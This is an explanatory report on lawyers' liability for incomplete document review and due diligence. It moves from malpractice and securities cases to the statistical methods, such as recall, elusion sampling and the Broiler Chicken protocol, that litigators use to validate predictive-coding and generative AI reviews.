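The best-known claim over delegated review arose from a lawsuit rather than a deal. Parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential communications between lawyer and client. J-M Manufacturing, a plastic pipe maker, hired the law firm McDermott Will & Emery to defend it against a whistleblower's claims about pipe sold to federal and state governments. *Amid rising fears of e-discovery malpractice, huge law firm faces client lawsuit* (Hilson and ACEDS staff, 2011), an article from an association of e-discovery specialists, gives J-M's account of what followed.

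About 160 people at J-M had records that the government had probably requested. McDermott and a government lawyer agreed on a list of keywords. An outside vendor, Stratify, then searched 1.3 million files for relevant and privileged documents, according to eDiscovery Daily's *J-M Manufacturing Tries to Clawback Privileged Documents*. The government returned the first set of documents after finding that many were privileged.

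For the second set, McDermott added human reviewers. eDiscovery Daily's *Third Party Vendors Named in McDermott eDiscovery Malpractice Case* says that a staffing company, Hudson Legal, sorted the documents already identified as potentially privileged. By J-M's count, the 250,000 records that reached the government still included about 3,900 privileged documents. The government passed the records to the whistleblower's lawyers, who refused to return the privileged ones, arguing that J-M had given up its right to confidentiality because its lawyers had already reviewed the documents twice.

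J-M replaced McDermott in March 2010 and sued the firm in a Los Angeles court in June 2011. It alleged that McDermott's lawyers had performed only "limited spot-checking" of the contract lawyers' work. According to J-M, they had not thoroughly reviewed how the contract lawyers categorised documents or conducted a further privilege review. J-M also alleged that the firm had added an undisclosed markup to what it paid the contract lawyers and vendors, and it asked for punitive damages.

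If J-M's figures are right, about 1.6% of the released records were privileged. A random sample of 50 records would have contained no privileged documents about 46% of the time, while a random sample of 300 would have contained at least one about 99% of the time. McDermott had reason to take a larger sample because the government had already found the same problem in the first set.

The staffing company's reviewers could correct only part of the error because they looked only at documents already identified as potentially privileged. If the filter missed a confidential email, they would not have seen it, and checking their decisions would not have revealed it either. The supervising lawyers would have had to sample the documents that the filter passed as safe. A deal team needs the same test for contracts marked "none found".

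McDermott called the claims baseless. In ABA Journal's *Malpractice Suit Targets Quality of BigLaw's Temporary Lawyers*, a McDermott spokesperson said that J-M had retained the contract lawyers and could not identify the documents that had supposedly harmed it. If J-M hired the reviewers, McDermott could argue that it had no duty to supervise them, or a narrower one. If J-M could not identify the documents, it would struggle to prove a loss. eDiscovery Daily also noted that the whistleblower case had not yet gone to trial, which made it hard to show that the release had cost J-M anything.

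Later in the same case, in 2011, with another law firm in charge, Stratify released about 9,650 files without first presenting them to any lawyer. The new firm said that about 500 of them were allegedly privileged. It could not have caught this error by checking its reviewers' work, because no reviewer had seen the files, but comparing the number of files released with the number reviewed would have revealed it.

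McDermott had the malpractice suit moved to federal court, and in September 2011 J-M asked to have it sent back to state court (Ryan, 2011, *J-M Wants McDermott Malpractice Suit In State Court*). The facts were still in dispute in February 2012, when Ritter (2012), in *Contracting for E-Discovery Competence*, advised companies to put supervision terms into their agreements with law firms. Later coverage is sparse, and it is unclear how the suit ended. It does not appear to have produced a ruling on how closely a lawyer must supervise outside reviewers.

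J-M's account therefore remains a set of allegations, although commentators at the time treated the filing as a turning point. CCBJ's *Keeping Your Outsourced Solution From Becoming A Problem* argued that reliance on technology can produce a defensible process without a defensible result. A malpractice court looks mainly at the process, so a carefully supervised review is not negligent even if it releases a few privileged documents. The client must also have suffered a loss, and a careless review causes none if no privileged documents are released.

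Stephen Gillers, a professor of legal ethics, said in 2011 that everyone accepted the need to supervise vendors but that the standards for doing so were imprecise, according to the blog Above the Law. Bar opinions have since added detail, but they don't have the authority of a court ruling.

### "Everything has been produced"

Logikcull's *False certifications and phantom legal hold underlie Big Law malpractice suit* describes another suit, brought by a Wisconsin maker of electronic headsets against two large law firms over documents the company had not handed over. In 2014, opposing lawyers asked the company's lawyer how it had searched for electronic documents. The lawyer replied that everything had been produced but, when pressed, admitted to not having run the search and not knowing the method. Some 375,000 documents that the company should have handed over were still missing.

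The company later settled the underlying case for $9 million and blamed its lawyers. The firms replied that the company had told employees to destroy evidence and would have had to settle anyway. When Logikcull, a software vendor, published its account, the court had not yet ruled on the firms' request to dismiss the claim. Courts also punish incomplete production directly, under litigation rules that do not apply to a private data room.

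Buyers' lawyers often receive answers like this lawyer's. A seller asked whether the data room contains every amendment will probably say yes. That answer is more reliable if the seller can also explain who looked, in which files, and whether they asked the people who manage the contracts. The headset maker's lawyer could not have answered such questions, and the opposing side discovered this by asking about the method.

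### Minutes that nobody had written up

Judges have ruled on incomplete investigations in securities cases. *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation*, decided in New York in 1968, concerned a builder of bowling alleys that had sold bonds to the public. The document describing the company to investors contained serious errors, such as overstating the orders on its books by about $4.5 million.

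Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the people who signed a misleading registration statement, the company's directors and the underwriters who sold the securities. Investors do not have to prove negligence, but any defendant other than the company can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation. According to LexPlug's *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation*, a summary for law students, outside directors and underwriters cannot meet that burden by relying passively on management's assurances.

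One defendant, Grant, was a director of BarChris and a partner in its law firm. Grant had drafted much of the document but had never asked to see the contracts behind the order figure. Grant also knew that nobody had written up the minutes of several recent executive committee meetings. An officer said the meetings had been routine, and Grant accepted this without looking at the officer's notes, which would have shown that the committee had discussed customers who were falling behind on their payments.

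The judge accepted that the company's officers had misled Grant and did not expect a lawyer to audit the company's books. But the judge held that Grant had not made a reasonable investigation, because Grant had skipped too many easy inquiries. The underwriters' lawyers had made almost no attempt to verify what management told them, and the judge held the underwriters responsible for their lawyers' failure. In the judge's view, a reasonable investigation required more than accurately reporting the data the company presented.

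That last point applies closely to AI review. A report that accurately describes 3,880 readable files is accurate only about the data the seller presented. *BarChris* suggests that somebody also has to ask whether the data is complete, especially when there is a sign that something is missing. The missing minutes were such a sign, and so is a fourth amendment that mentions a third amendment not in the files.

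But *BarChris* is limited authority for a malpractice claim. The investors sued Grant as a director and signatory, and the judge noted that this was not a malpractice action. The statute required the defendants to prove they had been careful, whereas a malpractice client must prove the lawyer was careless. The statute also protects public investors who cannot inspect the records themselves, while a corporate buyer can hire its own advisers and bargain for promises from the seller. Still, the decision shows what one judge expected of a reasonable investigation, and an expert witness could use it to argue for a similar standard in private deals.

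### One colleague's belief

Lawyers may also owe a duty to people who are not their clients. In many deals, the seller's lawyers write the buyer an opinion letter, a formal statement on legal points that the buyer will rely on. Quimbee's *Dean Foods Co. v. Pappathanasi* describes a Massachusetts case about such a letter. In 1998 Garelick Farms bought West Lynn Creamery, and the sellers' law firm, Rubin and Rudman, had to confirm that it knew of no pending investigation of the company.

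Barton, the partner responsible for the letter, knew that there had been a grand jury subpoena and a criminal investigation. Barton asked another partner, Altman, about them, and Altman believed the investigation had ended. Barton relied on that answer in the letter, but Altman did not know that Barton would use it there. The investigation was still open. West Lynn pleaded guilty in 2001, paid a fine of $7.2 million and spent almost $2.2 million on lawyers.

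The judge held the firm liable to the buyer for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it. The firm was liable even though its opinion letter said that it had relied on the sellers' promises and had not investigated independently. How far such wording limits lawyers' responsibility depends on the engagement and the report as well as the opinion letter.

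The letter would have passed an output check because it accurately repeated what Altman believed. The problem was how Barton obtained the information. Altman was answering a colleague's question about the status of a case, rather than verifying a statement on which a buyer would spend millions. A similar problem arises when a deal team copies an AI system's "none found" from a quick search into a memorandum as a firm conclusion. In both situations, the answer may have met a much lower standard than the conclusion requires.

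The same type of claim still gets past its early stages. In April 2024, a New York judge allowed a negligent misrepresentation claim against an attorney over a mistaken opinion letter to stand (Eilender, Kissane and colleagues, 2024, *Attorney's Mistaken Opinion Letter Supports Claim Against Him For Negligent Misrepresentation*). The attorney had given the letter, which referred to due diligence, to the purchaser of an interest in a real estate company. The claim did not depend on whether the attorney had meant to mislead anyone. The ruling did not establish that the attorney had been careless.

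### Which losses count in England

When a deal goes wrong, English courts limit the liability of a careless lawyer or other adviser by asking what the adviser's duty was for. The UK Supreme Court restated this test in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The building society, a small mutual lender, had bought interest rate swaps, contracts meant to protect it against changes in its borrowing costs. Its auditors, Grant Thornton, negligently advised that it could use an accounting method that kept swings in the swaps' value from affecting its reported capital. When the error came to light in 2013, the society had too little capital under the regulator's rules and closed the swaps early, at a cost of more than £32 million.

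The lower courts had held that this cost fell outside the auditors' duty. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the advice was meant to tell the society whether it could run its business this way within the capital rules, and the loss came from the risk that the advice was meant to help it assess. The court then halved the damages because the society had been too ambitious in buying swaps that did not match its mortgages.

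The judges kept an older test as a cross-check, which is whether the client would have suffered the same loss if the adviser's information had been correct. Suppose a due diligence report wrongly states that the manufacturer's supply contract has no change-of-control clause, and the supplier uses the clause to leave. If the statement had been true, the supplier could not have left on that ground, so the loss falls within the lawyers' duty. The buyer may also lose money because demand for the manufacturer's products collapses, but that loss falls outside the duty because it would have happened even if the report had been correct.

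Dimitrova, who called for clearer English guidance in an article on AI and due diligence, argues that an undiscovered liability would almost certainly fall within a solicitor's duty if the report certified that none existed, whether or not AI assisted the review. A report that lists the files nobody could read is different, because the solicitor has not told the buyer that those files are safe. Dimitrova adds that solicitors may owe a duty to lenders and investors who foreseeably rely on their reports.

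English law also differs from California law on how to treat uncertainty about the other side's reaction. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), which arose from a solicitor's work on an acquisition, the client must prove that it would probably have acted differently with proper advice. It then needs to show only a real chance that the other side would have agreed to better terms, and recovers damages in proportion to that chance. If the manufacturer's buyer would have asked the supplier for a waiver, and there was a 40% chance that the supplier would have agreed, an English court could award 40% of the loss. In California, a 40% chance would not be enough, although the buyer could still try to prove that it would have abandoned the deal.

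### Claims over AI review

Dimitrova described the first negligence case over AI-assisted due diligence as still to come. It is unclear whether any client has brought one since. A lack of well-known cases would not show that lawyers' AI reviews are reliable, because a missed clause can take years to surface, clients and insurers often settle privately, and many lawyer-client agreements send disputes to confidential arbitration.

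Court sanctions over invented citations are much more visible, but they are only a partial guide to malpractice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best known of these cases, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure that what they file is accurate. The judge also criticised the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

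A malpractice court would probably agree that lawyers cannot blame the software and that ignoring a warning makes things worse. The sanctions are weaker evidence of how much checking competence requires. A lawyer has no good excuse for not looking up a cited case, which takes a minute, but rereading every contract marked "none found" would take weeks. Judges can also sanction a lawyer whose client has lost nothing.

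A court deciding the manufacturer's case would therefore have to work from older decisions about people. Grant knew that the minutes were missing, but the manufacturer's lawyers did not know that the third amendment existed, because only the software had read the fourth. That difference could matter a great deal, since the lawyers could argue that nobody can follow up a warning they never received.

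The buyer would answer that the warning was in the firm's own files, and that the firm had chosen software to read them in place of an associate. The firm would be responsible if an associate had noticed the reference and said nothing. On this view, it should not escape responsibility by using software that nobody had told to look for references to missing documents. The buyer would also point out that negligence depends on what competent lawyers should have known, and that the judge in *BarChris* blamed Grant for contracts he had never asked to see.

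The buyer probably has the better argument here, because the reference was in the company's main supply contract, not in one of its many small purchase orders.

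## How do litigators show that a predictive-coding review was good enough?

To prove that the manufacturer's lawyers were careless, the buyer's expert would have to explain how competent lawyers test a document review that nobody has repeated by hand. Litigators have a settled method for this and deal lawyers don't, because each side in a lawsuit must search its own files for the documents its opponent has requested, and the opponent has good reason to doubt the search. Lawyers call this stage e-discovery when the files are electronic.

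Litigators have a person read a random sample of the documents, including some that the review set aside, and use it to estimate how much the review missed. They still disagree about which documents belong in the sample and how much of the result to share with the other side.

### Why litigators measure what they missed

In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron published a study of lawyers and paralegals who searched the files of a case about a train accident in the San Francisco Bay Area. For each of 51 topics, the searchers tried different keywords and read the results until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite a later experiment in which most participants thought they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents,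 but the average was 7%.

The lawyers in the 1985 study had some reason for confidence, because 79% of the documents they found were relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often assume a search was thorough when a high share of its results are correct. A deal lawyer who checks only the passages an AI review cites can make the same mistake.

### Three ways for software to sort documents

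Predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review (TAR), is software that identifies relevant documents by learning from lawyers' decisions. Litigators use it to cut costs, since one person reading 300 documents a day would need about nine years to read a million.

In TAR 1, the early form, training is a separate first stage. Lawyers mark a training set of documents as relevant or not, and the software looks for language patterns that distinguish the two groups. Experts also mark a random control set, which is not used for training. The team compares the software's predictions with the experts' decisions on the control set and adds training documents until the predictions stop improving. The software then scores the whole collection, and lawyers read only the documents above a chosen score.

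The later form, TAR 2 or continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. The software gives reviewers the documents it ranks most likely to be relevant, then uses each decision to re-rank the rest. Reviewers stop when few of the highest-ranked remaining documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack, who own the trademark "Continuous Active Learning", consider this method the most effective when people will read every document before handing it over.

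In the newest form of predictive coding, a lawyer writes instructions on what is relevant, and a large language model applies them to each document. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law journal article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, reports that the first commercial products used the language model within the TAR 1 procedure. Experts still mark a control set, but when the predictions are poor, the team rewrites the instructions instead of adding training documents. Due diligence software works in much the same way when it applies a lawyer's written question to every contract.

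### Recall, precision and elusion

Three measures describe the result of a review, whichever software produced it:

- Recall = relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents in the collection
- Precision = relevant documents found ÷ all documents marked relevant
- Elusion = relevant documents among those set aside ÷ all documents set aside

Suppose a review of 100,000 documents marks 12,000 as relevant, and a check shows that 75% of them are. The review has found 9,000 relevant documents. Lawyers then read a random 1,500 of the 88,000 documents set aside and find that 15 are relevant. Elusion is 1%, which suggests that the review missed about 880 relevant documents. Recall is therefore 9,000 ÷ 9,880, or about 91%.

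The lawyers read only a sample, so the true number of missed documents could be higher or lower. With 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the 95% confidence interval for elusion is about 0.6% to 1.6%, or roughly 490 to 1,450 missed documents. If the 9,000 figure is right, recall is between about 86% and 95%.

A review with an elusion rate of 1% can have recall far below 99%. Grossman and Cormack give the extreme case of a collection in which 1% of documents are relevant and a review finds none of them, so elusion is 1% and recall is zero. Precision can also be poor when recall is high. In a lawsuit over airline fares, one defendant handed over about 3.5 million documents and achieved 97% recall, but only about 600,000 were relevant.

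Recall is hardest to estimate when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant, and a review that marks 8,500 as relevant. Lawyers read 1,500 of the documents left unmarked and find ten relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, but the 95% range runs from about 41% to 83%. The sample is as large as in the first example, but ten relevant documents are too few for a precise estimate. Change-of-control clauses, which appeared in 2% of the contracts in an earlier example, pose the same problem.

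### How courts came to accept predictive coding

Courts rarely asked for proof that manual review worked, because lawyers on both sides understood it and had no alternative. They began asking when lawyers started using software to review documents. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to expressly approve the use of machine learning to select the documents a party hands over. He said that if a party challenged the method before him, he would want to know what the lawyers had done and whether the results had reasonably high recall and precision, and that he might be less interested in how the vendor's software worked.

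Peck did not agree in advance to accept the software's results. He thought courts probably could not decide when a review could stop until the lawyers had trained the software and checked its output. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), he called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents if it wants to. By the end of 2016, courts in Ireland, England and Australia had approved the method too.

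Judges then had to decide who must test the result. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the parties disagreed about whether a drug company had to sample the documents its review had set aside, or whether its opponents first had to identify gaps in what they received. The judge observed that the answer is sometimes bad, so parties and their lawyers "would rather not know". Opponents can rarely identify gaps, because they have never seen the documents set aside. A buyer is in a weaker position still, because it relies on its own lawyers' report and has no opponent to examine the review.

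Peck's question would also suit a malpractice court. A judge could ask whether the lawyers had sampled the language model's "none found" answers, and what they discovered, without understanding how the model works.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The most influential test comes from a price-fixing case against chicken producers. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois adopted a procedure signed by Maura Grossman, the computer scientist and lawyer whom it had appointed as special master to help manage the case. It applies once a party believes it has identified substantially all the relevant documents, and it works as follows for a TAR review:

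1. The party divides its collection into three groups: documents the review marked relevant, documents a human reviewer read and rejected, and documents nobody read because the software ranked them too low.
2. It draws 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents and removes any sign of which group each came from or how anyone had marked it.
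4. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 and decides which are relevant. This lawyer may have worked on the original review.
5. The party uses these decisions to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, and divides the number found by the total to get recall.
6. The opponent receives the estimate, a list of the decisions and copies of the relevant documents the review had missed, except privileged ones. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete, and the special master decides if they cannot agree.

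A party that used only human reviewers follows the same steps with two groups, drawing 2,500 documents from those the reviewers rejected. The court thus did not treat human reading as proof of a good review.

The third step matters because people who know that a document came from the rejected pile expect it to be irrelevant. A deal team could likewise mix flagged contracts with "none found" contracts before a senior lawyer reads them, but it could not use the same sample sizes. One reader can review 3,000 litigation documents in ten days at 300 a day. Reading 3,000 contracts at half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, and most data rooms hold fewer than 3,000 contracts.

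*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the group | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
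| Estimated relevant in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The review found 225,000 of an estimated 605,000 relevant documents, so its recall was 37%. Reviewers had read most of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them.

The order sets no pass mark. It treats recall of about 70% to 80%, measured in this way, as consistent with an adequate review but not as proof of one. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important or just repeat others. That second test matters more in due diligence, where a single missed contract can be decisive.

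The 70% to 80% range is low partly because lawyers disagree about relevance. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally competent teams review the same documents, each marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents the other marked. So even a careful review will rarely score much above 70% against an independent reader without help from technology or quality control. It is usually easier to tell whether a contract contains a change-of-control clause than whether an email is relevant to a dispute, so a deal team should expect better agreement and can demand a higher score.

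The protocol assumes that the collection is complete, so it cannot detect documents that a party never collected. But another part of the same order requires each party to disclose documents that its software still cannot process when discovery ends, for example because they are encrypted. A similar rule in the manufacturer's deal would have alerted the buyer to the 120 scans.

### Why an elusion sample alone can mislead

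Many litigators run a shorter test, called an elusion test. They sample only the documents that nobody read, estimate how many of them are relevant and use that estimate to calculate recall. In a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith, one of its lawyers calls it the most frequently used form of validation and suggests sampling about 2,600 documents.

The shortcut assumes that reviewers correctly judged every document they read. In the example of five million documents, it would count all 250,000 documents marked relevant as correct and ignore the 300,000 that reviewers wrongly rejected. Recall would appear to be 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%, whereas the fuller test gives 37%.

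O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two tests in a real lawsuit over the failure of an Irish insurer, with claims of about $1 billion. Ten barristers used two predictive-coding tools to search 169,000 documents for ten topics. They stopped after three consecutive batches of 200 documents in which fewer than 5% were relevant. For one of the tools, a leading provider's product, the researchers estimated recall twice, once with the provider's elusion test, carried out by the same barristers, and once with an independent person's blind review of a sample from every group. The case settled before they could finish, but six topics have both estimates.

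| Topic | Recall by elusion test | Recall by blind sample of all groups |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance reserves | 94% | 65% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 69% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% |
| Audit work | 40% | 24% |
| Dealings with a separate entity | 67% | 42% |
| Bank financing and guarantees | 91% | 55% |

The elusion test gave the higher figure on five of the six topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. O'Halloran and colleagues offer several reasons. When relevant documents are rare, a sample of unread documents may contain none, which makes recall look almost perfect. When they are common, recall can look high despite a substantial number of misses, because the review has already found so many. The barristers were also testing their own review, and they knew that the software had set these documents aside and that the review was nearly over.

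The test was also unstable. When an independent reviewer reread the elusion samples, estimated recall fell from 91% to 40% on bank financing and rose from 67% to 93% on dealings with the separate entity. Judging a few documents differently can change the estimate a lot.

The study has weaknesses. Grossman and Cormack co-wrote it, and the rival tool, which performed better, was theirs. Part of the gap may also come from honest disagreement between the barristers and the independent reviewer, which only the blind test would count as an error. But the law firm Redgrave found the same pattern in a June 2026 study, which ACEDS quotes. In a regulatory matter, an elusion sample put recall at 100%, because none of the sampled documents was relevant. An expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection put it at 64%. Redgrave explains that contract reviewers had rejected relevant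 documents, which an elusion sample never includes.

Some judges now require the longer test. In 2024 the federal court handling sexual assault claims against Uber rejected the company's proposal to use only an elusion sample and required samples from all three groups, in the same sizes as in *Broiler Chicken*. In April 2025 a magistrate judge in New Jersey ordered a defendant in a dispute over insulin prices to follow the *Broiler Chicken* method. The judge was reluctant to impose a method on a party searching its own files, but feared that the defendant's proposal would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

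Litigators can also test the unread documents by searching them for specific terms. Ahmadia and colleagues note that in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), the results of one additional search term cast doubt on an elusion test. A deal team could search its "none found" contracts in the same way, using phrases such as "transfer of a majority of the shares".

### When people correct the software

Reviewers' mistakes also matter in deciding whether a person should check the documents that software marks relevant. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) examined a production of about four million documents. Experts reread 1,602 documents that the software had scored highly and reviewers had then checked. The reviewers' work raised precision from 78% to 86%, so the opponent received fewer irrelevant documents. But it lowered recall from an assumed 75% to about 72%,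 because the reviewers had rejected 218 documents, 57 of which the experts considered relevant.

Grossman and Cormack found an error in the study's first version, which reported a precision gain of nearly 16 points instead of eight. They also called the study's conclusion unremarkable, since such a review simply trades recall for precision. Keeling and colleagues consider that trade worthwhile because it protects clients from disclosing sensitive material.

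A buyer's lawyers disclose nothing to an opponent, so they gain less from the trade. If a senior lawyer wrongly dismisses a clause that the AI flagged, the contract is grouped with the cleared ones and the buyer never learns of the clause. A sample of only the AI's "none found" answers would miss that mistake, so the team would also have to sample the findings its lawyers overruled.

The same production shows how much a recall figure depends on the method. Keeling and colleagues estimated recall at 92.7% for all the documents handed over, using a sample of documents excluded from the review. They attribute much of the difference from 72% to attachments, which the party had to produce along with relevant emails even when the software scored them low. But such a sample also leaves out relevant documents that reviewers rejected. Grossman and Cormack advise against comparing recall figures unless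 the same independent reader provided the benchmark for both.

### Validating generative AI review

For reviews in which a model follows written instructions, Ahmadia and colleagues propose three steps. First, lawyers develop the instructions on a small, varied set of documents, reading the model's decisions and explanations. Then they validate the instructions on a random sample of about 1,000 documents from the whole collection, and return to the first step if recall or precision falls short. Once the instructions pass, the lawyers apply them to the whole collection. The person writing the instructions should not be the one who marked the control documents, or the test will only confirm that person's reading of those documents.

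The order is useful because a failed test wastes little work. A law firm using TAR 1 has to mark many documents before it can measure anything, whereas lawyers can write and test new instructions in an afternoon. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend testing again if the instructions, the model or the collection changes, and usually once more at the end.

The article acknowledges that a sample of 1,000 has limits. If 2% of the documents are relevant, the sample will contain only about 20 relevant ones. The model's own explanation doesn't replace the sample, because it can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In one case study the article cites, generative AI was good at nuanced questions about content but weaker on questions that combine several criteria or depend on dates. Many due diligence questions are of the second kind, such as which customer contracts worth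 more than $1 million expire within a year of closing.

Early accuracy results are favourable. Relativity reported recall of 96% for its generative AI and about 55% for human reviewers. Relativity was testing its own product, however, and three of the 2026 article's five authors work there. The human figure is still plausible, because earlier research cited by Grossman and Cormack found that reviewers' recall averaged 59%.

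Generative AI may also make the testing simpler. If the model classifies every document and no one overrules it, there are no reviewer rejections to sample, so a blind sample of the documents it accepted and those it set aside covers the whole collection. Once people start correcting its answers, the documents they reject need to be sampled as a third group.

Ahmadia and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no judicial precedent on generative AI review. The Uber and insulin orders concern predictive coding, but their reasoning would apply just as well to a language model, because a blind sample measures the result regardless of which tool produced it.

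### Where the experts disagree

Grossman and Cormack recommend separate samples from each group, as in the chicken case, with 2,400 documents in all. Ahmadia and colleagues prefer one random sample from the whole collection for most cases, because it is simpler to explain. They would also let the blind reader see the original decisions afterwards and change their own, as long as the team logs every change. This second look may correct mistakes, but it also brings back some of the pressure to agree that blind reading removes.

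There is no settled threshold for recall either. The Reed Smith lawyers say that recall above 80% is generally considered sufficient. O'Halloran and colleagues regard 75% or more as reasonably high if the lawyers have measured it properly, and Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed target because the stakes differ from case to case. Recall figures from different tests are also not directly comparable, so a review that scores 75% on a blind sample of every group may well be better than one that scores 80% on an elusion test.

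Disclosure is the most contentious question for generative AI. Reed Smith's lawyers expect opponents to ask for the AI's written instructions, earlier versions of them, and the documents for which two versions gave different results. They call such requests overreach. They also advise parties to be careful about what they agree to, because courts will hold them to it. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that instructions may reveal a lawyer's view of the case, which the law often protects, and suggest disclosing the method and the overall results instead. This dispute should not arise between a buyer and its own lawyers, because the buyer is their client and can ask to see both the instructions and the test results.

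No official body has settled these arguments. In January 2021, Grossman and Cormack wrote that no organisation had set standards for TAR or certified any tools, and that the international standard for e-discovery, ISO/IEC 27050, did not cover how to measure effectiveness. That still seems to be the case. Writing five years later, Ahmadia and colleagues rely on court orders and their own framework, and describe judges' guidance as sparse.

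Litigators defend a review by showing that they chose a reasonable test and followed it. Ahmadia and colleagues advise them to write down, before the review begins, their target recall, how they will draw the sample, who will read it and what result would make them do more work. They say one page is enough in a simple case. A deal team could write the same page on the day the data room opens, before anyone knows which result would suit the team.

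## What happens in e-discovery when documents never reached the review?

The tests litigators run on a review cannot detect documents that nobody collected, so those documents have no effect on the recall figure. American courts address this problem by separately requiring a lawyer who answers a request for documents to make a reasonable inquiry into what the client holds, and judges have penalised both lawyers and clients when nobody made one.

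### What recall leaves out

In the earlier example, a review of 100,000 documents found 9,000 of about 9,880 relevant ones, so its recall was about 91%. Suppose a sales manager's phone, which nobody collected, held another 5,000 relevant messages. The review would then have found 9,000 of 14,880 relevant documents, or about 60%, but the lawyers would still estimate 91% from their sample. A larger sample would only make that estimate more precise. Even if the lawyers read all 88,000 documents that the review had set aside, they would find the 880 it missed and none of the messages.

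The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a template agreement for the two sides in a lawsuit, distinguishes the "Collected Set", which holds whatever a party has identified as potentially subject to review, from the "Review Set", the part that people or software then review. The standard recall estimate covers only the Review Set. The protocol's procedures start after collection, but its commentary says that a party should disclose the dates, people and sources its collection covered. If the other side objects, they should sample the disputed source or consult someone who knows how the organisation keeps its files.

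Parties often shrink the collection before review, for instance by keeping only documents that contain certain keywords. Sampling can test this step, because the party still has the documents it excluded. Under the protocol, the party samples 400 of the documents it kept and 6,000 of those it excluded, and someone reads them all without knowing which group each came from. The filter passes if the excluded group holds no more than about a tenth as many relevant documents as the kept group. The party must also change or drop the filter if the sample contains even one excluded document that is both important and the only source of its information.

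Losses at the two stages add up. Suppose a filter keeps 10,000 relevant documents and excludes 1,000, which just passes the numerical test. If the review then finds 75% of the 10,000, which also passes, the other side receives 7,500 of 11,000 relevant documents, or 68%. In a 2021 antitrust case about the industrial chemicals diisocyanates, a federal court ordered an "end-to-end" estimate that counts both losses. That estimate also starts from the Collected Set, so it would still omit the sales manager's phone.

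### Keywords before predictive coding

The best-known dispute over such a filter concerned Biomet, a maker of hip implants that faced claims from hundreds of patients. In April 2013, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation*, had to decide whether the company's search was good enough. Biomet had collected 19.5 million documents, cut them to 3.9 million with keywords, and then to 2.5 million by removing duplicates, before applying predictive coding. The plaintiffs wanted it to start again and apply predictive coding to all 19.5 million.

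Judge Robert Miller refused to order a new search. Biomet's samples suggested that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents containing none of the keywords were relevant, which the judge took to mean that a new search would find only a "comparatively modest number" more. Biomet had already spent about $1.07 million, and starting again would have cost it at least another million. The judge accepted that predictive coding might have found more than keywords did, but concluded that the likely benefit did not justify the expense unless the plaintiffs paid for the search themselves.

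The excluded group was so large that even small percentages of it amounted to many relevant documents. Backstop LLP, which sold predictive coding, calculated in *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) that between about 86,000 and 207,000 of the 15.6 million excluded documents were relevant. Depending on where the true figures lay within the sampling ranges, the keywords had kept anywhere from 22% to 82% of the relevant documents. At the middle of each range, about 147,000 of 374,000 relevant documents were excluded, so the keywords kept about 61%. If predictive coding then found 75% of those, Biomet would have handed over less than half of the relevant documents.

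Backstop had a commercial interest in the answer, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) also concluded that the keywords might have excluded more relevant documents than they retrieved. Even on the figures most favourable to Biomet, the keywords excluded more than one relevant document for every five they kept, so the filter would have failed the test in the 2023 protocol.

Biomet had offered to let the plaintiffs suggest more keywords. They declined, partly because they did not know the company's terminology. A buyer's lawyers have the same difficulty when they write search terms for a business that is new to them.

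The dispute was only about how Biomet handled the 19.5 million documents it had collected. In August 2013 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana called that collection "the universe as Biomet saw it". Sampling it could not show whether Biomet had overlooked a phone or a filing cabinet.

### Reasonable inquiry

In federal lawsuits, Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when documents never reached the review, but it does not guarantee that the other side will receive every document. A lawyer who signs an answer to a request for documents certifies that it complies with the rules, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry". Berman (2025), in *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches*, explains that the committee that wrote the rule wanted lawyers to "stop and think" before signing. Judges decide whether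 the inquiry was reasonable from all the circumstances, and a lawyer's sincere belief in the client's account is not enough.

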